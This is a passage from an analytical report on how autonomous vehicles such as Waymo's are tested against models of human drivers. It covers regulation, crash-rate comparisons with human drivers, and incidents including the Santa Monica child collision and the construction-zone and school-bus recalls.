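Waymo fitted this line to real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The modeled driver responds quickly to a pedestrian who suddenly appears, and more slowly to a car that drifts out of its lane. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. This favors the human model, since a real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

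Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo tested its software on over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist, including people stepping out from behind double-parked vehicles. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury than NIEON. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed, but they don't give the scores for each group.

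Passing each of 35 groups is much better evidence about emergencies than one overall score. But the groups average about 370 scenarios each, so a system can still pass a group overall while failing in one kind of emergency.

The tests cover only emergencies that somebody else starts. They also leave out what happens next, such as another vehicle hitting the car after it swerves around a pedestrian. Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate.

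Kusano and colleagues also checked the scenarios against test driving. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a safety driver had taken over. The library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Many of these involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases, but even a library of this size can apparently have large gaps.

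### ReD, Waymo's newer virtual driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. ReD also models how the person's expectations change and which manoeuvre they choose. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works:

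1. The virtual driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows, and doesn't notice very slow growth.
2. It imagines several ways the other vehicle might move. At first it mostly expects the vehicle to obey the rules, but it drops that assumption if the vehicle breaks them.
3. Surprise builds up as events depart from what it expected. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.
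4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash with staying in lane, keeping its speed and not braking or steering harshly.
5. If it has to brake, moving its foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, the driver is following a car at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, and it takes another 0.6 seconds for its surprise to rise enough to change its plan. Switching pedals brings its total response time to 1.4 seconds.

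Schumann and colleagues fitted the model by hand to human data for a braking car ahead and for an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. They then tested it, unchanged, on a scenario where a car turns into the driver's path at a junction, and report that it reproduced people's timing and choice of manoeuvre too. It was less accurate about how quickly people steer away from an oncoming car. None of the three scenarios involves a pedestrian, so these results are little evidence of how well ReD represents a person driving past the van.

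ReD crashes in some emergencies much as people do, which is a problem if it is used as a pass mark. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and ReD crashed in 82 per cent of runs. That fell to 52 per cent when ReD could compare ten times as many plans. A policy that only has to match ReD could therefore crash in four out of five such emergencies and pass, even though a computer that compared more plans would avoid many of them. Waymo calls ReD a "careful, competent" driver and may use stricter settings than the paper does. Waymo hasn't said in its announcement how its own car compares with ReD.

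### Who sets the scenarios and the pass mark

The main objection to these tests is that Waymo picks the scenarios, builds the human model and decides how fast it reacts. Small choices can change the result. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the event unfolds in 0.1 s and $b$ is 0.6. If $a$ is 0.5 s, the model driver responds after 0.56 s and just stops in time. If $a$ is 0.8 s, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, so Waymo's car is allowed to collide too.

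Kusano and colleagues confirm that Waymo sets the strictness of the test by changing $a$, and add that it uses a stricter value for pedestrians and cyclists and tightens both values over time. The human model, NIEON, isn't entirely independent of the car. In one case, a software update made the car brake earlier for a pedestrian, which also changed when NIEON began to react. If NIEON starts from the car's own approach speed, a car that passes the van too fast makes the test easier to pass. Waymo says that ReD can anticipate danger and avoid entering a conflict, which could fix this problem.

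Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how it behaves, but they would also need scenarios that Waymo didn't choose. Liu and colleagues designed their tests for independent assessors who know nothing about the car's software. Another approach is the driving challenge that KE:SAI helps to run. It tests research policies in closed loop on thousands of private scenes from ten countries, and every team gets the same number of attempts, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test.

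### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation that countries can write into their own law.

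According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout the company, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their cars after release. They must also present a *safety case*, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley notes that there is no single performance figure to meet. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs separates normal driving, critical situations and system failures, a much coarser division than Waymo's 35 groups.

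This approach lets the rules cover very different systems, but much depends on the manufacturer's argument and the assessor's judgement. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national authorisation scheme for driverless cars and requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't list the emergencies in which a car has to meet that standard.

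In the United States, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. It does not require NHTSA to approve a driving policy before release, although the agency can order a recall afterwards. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

None of the three appears to require a separate result for each scenario class, so a policy could meet an overall standard and still be worse than people in one kind of emergency. For example, human drivers might crash 30 times per 10 million miles, with one of those crashes involving a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. A policy that crashes 10 times over the same distance would have a third as many crashes overall, but if three of them involved such pedestrians, its rate for that kind of crash would be three times the human rate.

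Providing evidence for each class would not require very many simulated tests. If a policy passes about 300 randomly drawn tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than 1 per cent of that class. Testing 35 classes this way would take 10,500 tests, fewer than Waymo ran in 2022. If a class occurs once in 10 million miles, a failure rate below 1 per cent means less than one crash of that kind per billion miles, provided the simulator is accurate and someone other than the developer draws the tests.

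## Reading the record of driverless cars on public roads

Tests before release depend on the scenarios or traffic model that someone chose, so they can miss kinds of emergency that a fleet meets on public roads. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven far enough without a human driver that their injury crash rate could be compared with human drivers'.

### Waymo's crash rates through June 2026

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars were in 0.67 reported-injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82 per cent lower. Waymo's rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower than the human rate.

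The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, which means about 3 instead of about 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

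The table shows crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault. The human column gives the number of such crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
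| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo car, but the page doesn't list who was at fault. The difference is smaller for head-on crashes. Airbags went off in 9 of them, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, and that gap could easily be chance.

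A low crash rate can come from handling emergencies well or from getting into fewer of them. If Waymo's cars met half as many emergencies as human drivers do, and were 64 per cent less likely to crash in each one, their crash rate would be 82 per cent lower (0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18). It would also be 82 per cent lower if they met 82 per cent fewer emergencies and handled each one no better than people do. Waymo designs its cars not to speed, and they can't be drunk or distracted, so they probably create fewer emergencies. The published data include only crashes, so the two effects can't be separated. Pedestrians benefit either way, but we can't tell from the crash rate how the policy responds once someone has stepped out from behind a van.

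### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every driverless-car operator, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. The human benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes.

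Police never hear about many minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo in effect divides the human rate by 0.68 to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer.

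The unit of comparison also matters, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles were involved in those crashes per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash nearly three-quarters more often.

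Human drivers' injury crash rates vary a lot by city, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differ.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers only, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. If sober drivers' injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs.

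### What critics say about the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports two reservations from analysts: the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, and the worst crashes are rare. According to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety points out that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. Waymo's entire record is less than 0.01 per cent of that.

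Waymo correctly replies that precision depends on the smaller of the two groups. With about 183 injury crashes, the random error in Waymo's rate is around 7 per cent, and that error would be the same even if Americans drove ten times as far. But a precise rate for mapped streets in five warm areas can't be applied to snow, country roads or freeways. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison.

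Another objection is that the cars never carry a driver and often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less common, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and the two vehicles behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't count. Waymo excludes these crashes to match police data, which also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. As a result, the comparison omits some of the harm a badly placed car can do to others.

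Waymo did this analysis itself, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage to check the results. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, used insurance claims instead of police records. It found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars.

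### Other operators

Comparable crash rates for other companies are much harder to find. NHTSA's order covers their crashes too, but calculating a fair rate also requires their mileage, broken down by place. On Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, says he hopes other companies will publish the same detail.

A small fleet's crash rate reveals little. Cruise had one pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's comparison, there would have been about 1.7 such crashes over five million miles. No one could have told from those numbers that a Cruise car might drag a person it had hit.

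### How many miles would show that deaths are no more common

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet had exactly that death rate, its chance of driving $m$ miles without a death would be $e^{-1.2m/10^8}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent at

$$m=\frac{3.0}{1.2}\times10^8=250\text{ million miles}$$

If a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles. Reaching the same conclusion takes about 395 million miles if there has been one death, and about 525 million if there have been two.

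Waymo's cars have driven slightly more than 250 million miles, but its published figures don't show whether they pass this test. Any fatal crashes are included in the three or so serious ones. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a comparison.

In 2016, researchers at RAND, a US think tank, did the same calculation with the lower death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's commercial fleet went from a total of just over 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271 million in June, a pace that would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. The RAND researchers also found that estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, which is still far beyond Waymo's total.

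The national death rate is also a poor benchmark because it mixes city streets with country roads and freeways. If human drivers caused 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets a fleet uses, a fleet no better than those drivers would have a 22 per cent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, and passing the test would take 500 million miles. Comparing less severe crashes on the same streets is therefore more informative than counting deaths. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 17 times the national death rate, so a difference shows up much sooner.

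Waymo has run its software in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the cars would prevent deaths, but only as far as the simulations are accurate.

Even 271 million miles would include only about 27 instances of an emergency that occurs once in 10 million miles. If Waymo's cars had avoided a crash every time, their true failure rate in that kind of emergency could still be as high as 10 per cent.

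### The child in Santa Monica

The collision near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is one of the few emergencies for which the car's speeds are public. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph and hit her near its front right headlight, at under 6 mph by Waymo's account. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

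In Waymo's model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, compared with the car's 6 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s², the model driver starts braking only about a quarter of a second later than the car did. That delay matters a great deal to the child, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

The approach speed also mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance lowers the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph lowers the square from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached her.

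According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding in the 15-mph zone. That is possible, but the published numbers don't establish it. If the car began braking 3 m before the impact, it had about 9 m to speed up from 15 to 17 mph, which takes only gentle acceleration. The car's log would settle the question.

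NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car showed appropriate caution. Waymo's model of a human driver doesn't settle that question, because a careful person who noticed all this might already have been driving at 12 mph. NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

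According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one case of a Waymo car making contact with a child before the collision outside the school. Two cases are far too few to calculate a useful rate of contact with children.

### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a software fix

Waymo's worst documented weakness in 2026, driving into construction zones, hardly affects its crash rate. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone.

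These 13 cases come from Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing also mentions "other events", so ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports "at least 13". On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars for a software update, which it began installing on 16 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give these zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

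The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It also describes a car that tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Soon afterwards, Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued a second recall, covering 4,488 cars. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while engineers worked on a lasting one.

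Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 24 per cent per entry, and the people at risk include construction workers on foot.

Fifteen of the 24 incidents happened on three days. Unlike human drivers, the cars all run much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one is likely to mislead the next one to arrive. The usual margins of error are based on events being independent, so they are too narrow when one site can mislead seven cars in a day. With less luck, the first sign of the problem could have been several crashes on the same night.

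These reports don't show whether the June software helped. Eleven incidents in 40 days could be an improvement if the cars were driving many more freeway miles than in spring, but Waymo's safety page doesn't give freeway mileage separately. It also doesn't give the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes.

The 82 per cent figure includes none of this because the incidents caused no reported injuries, the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the data stop in June. Someone looking only at the crash rate would have had no reason to expect a freeway ban five months later.

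### School buses, floods, hand signals and emergency scenes

School buses are another case where a fix didn't fully work. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing. Topka, who heads defect investigations at NHTSA, quotes a letter that lists 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses in Austin. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that some cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on too early.

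Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

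The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. If the fleet drove three times as far after the update as before it, and the update halved the rate of incidents per mile, 60 per cent of the incidents would still come after the update. But the update clearly did not end the problem, and a company that had tested it on a wide range of stopped buses should have found that out before the regulator did.

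Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), describes an interim remedy that uses weather limits and altered maps to change where and when the cars drive. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't teach the policy to stop for deep water. It also relies on predicting where the water will be, and in November cars got stuck in flooded San Francisco streets.

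Waymo issued its other November recall because some cars didn't stay stopped when police officers directing traffic by hand signalled them to. Rivers reports that Waymo had already corrected the software by the time it filed the recall.

Emergency scenes are a problem for more than one company. *Self-Driving Cars Keep Blocking First Responders* (Torres, 2026) reports that NHTSA sees a "pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of ambulances and fire engines, and that its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this "unacceptable". Cars have driven into active scenes and stopped there. San Francisco says a stationary car delayed an ambulance during the city's power cut. If a patient died because of such a delay, the death might never enter a crash database, because no vehicle had hit anything.

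Most of these failures happened in the slower kind of rare situation, where a car has time to stop and ask for help. Waymo's record is much better with pedestrians, cyclists and cars crossing its path, where it may have a second or two to react. One likely reason is that these encounters are more common. Waymo says its cars regularly meet pedestrians who appear from behind parked cars, so its engineers have many real cases to learn from and to check their simulator against. Another is that a car can usually respond to a person in the road by braking, whatever the person is doing, but it has to understand what an officer's gesture or a line of cones means.

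### Which part of the system failed?

To learn from these events, a developer needs to know whether the car failed to detect something, had a wrong map, or detected everything and chose badly, because each problem needs a different fix. The public record contains only hints about which of these happened.

| Event | What is public about the cause |
|---|---|
| Flooded road | The car detected the water and drove on, so the decision was wrong |
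| Phoenix construction zones | The cars did not recognise the ramp closures |
| Bay Area construction zones | The cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| School buses | The cars stopped or began to stop, then moved too early |
| Santa Monica | Waymo says the car detected the child at once; the investigators have not determined a cause |

Even in the flood case, it is unclear what went wrong. The car detected water but may have misjudged the depth, in which case continuing was reasonable given what it had measured. For the Bay Area, Waymo wrote "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars made each mistake. The space for a defect's cause on NHTSA's recall form is blank in both the flood and the June freeway filings.

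It is just as hard to tell which part of the system produced the good results. Waymo trains and tests its system with closed-loop simulation and reinforcement learning, and runs tens of billions of miles in simulation. A separate AI model searches real and simulated drives for bad behaviour. On the road, the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, a layer that checks every proposed path, and remote staff. Any of these could have prevented a crash that the policy alone would have caused.

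The record is therefore evidence about a learned driving system with many supports, in real emergencies as well as ordinary traffic. It provides very little evidence about offline reinforcement learning, because nobody has published a crash rate for a fleet whose policy learned from recordings alone. A company with Waymo's logs could partly test such a policy without putting it on the road. It could train the policy on the recordings, run it in simulations of emergencies the company's cars have actually met, and count how many more end in a crash than did on the road.
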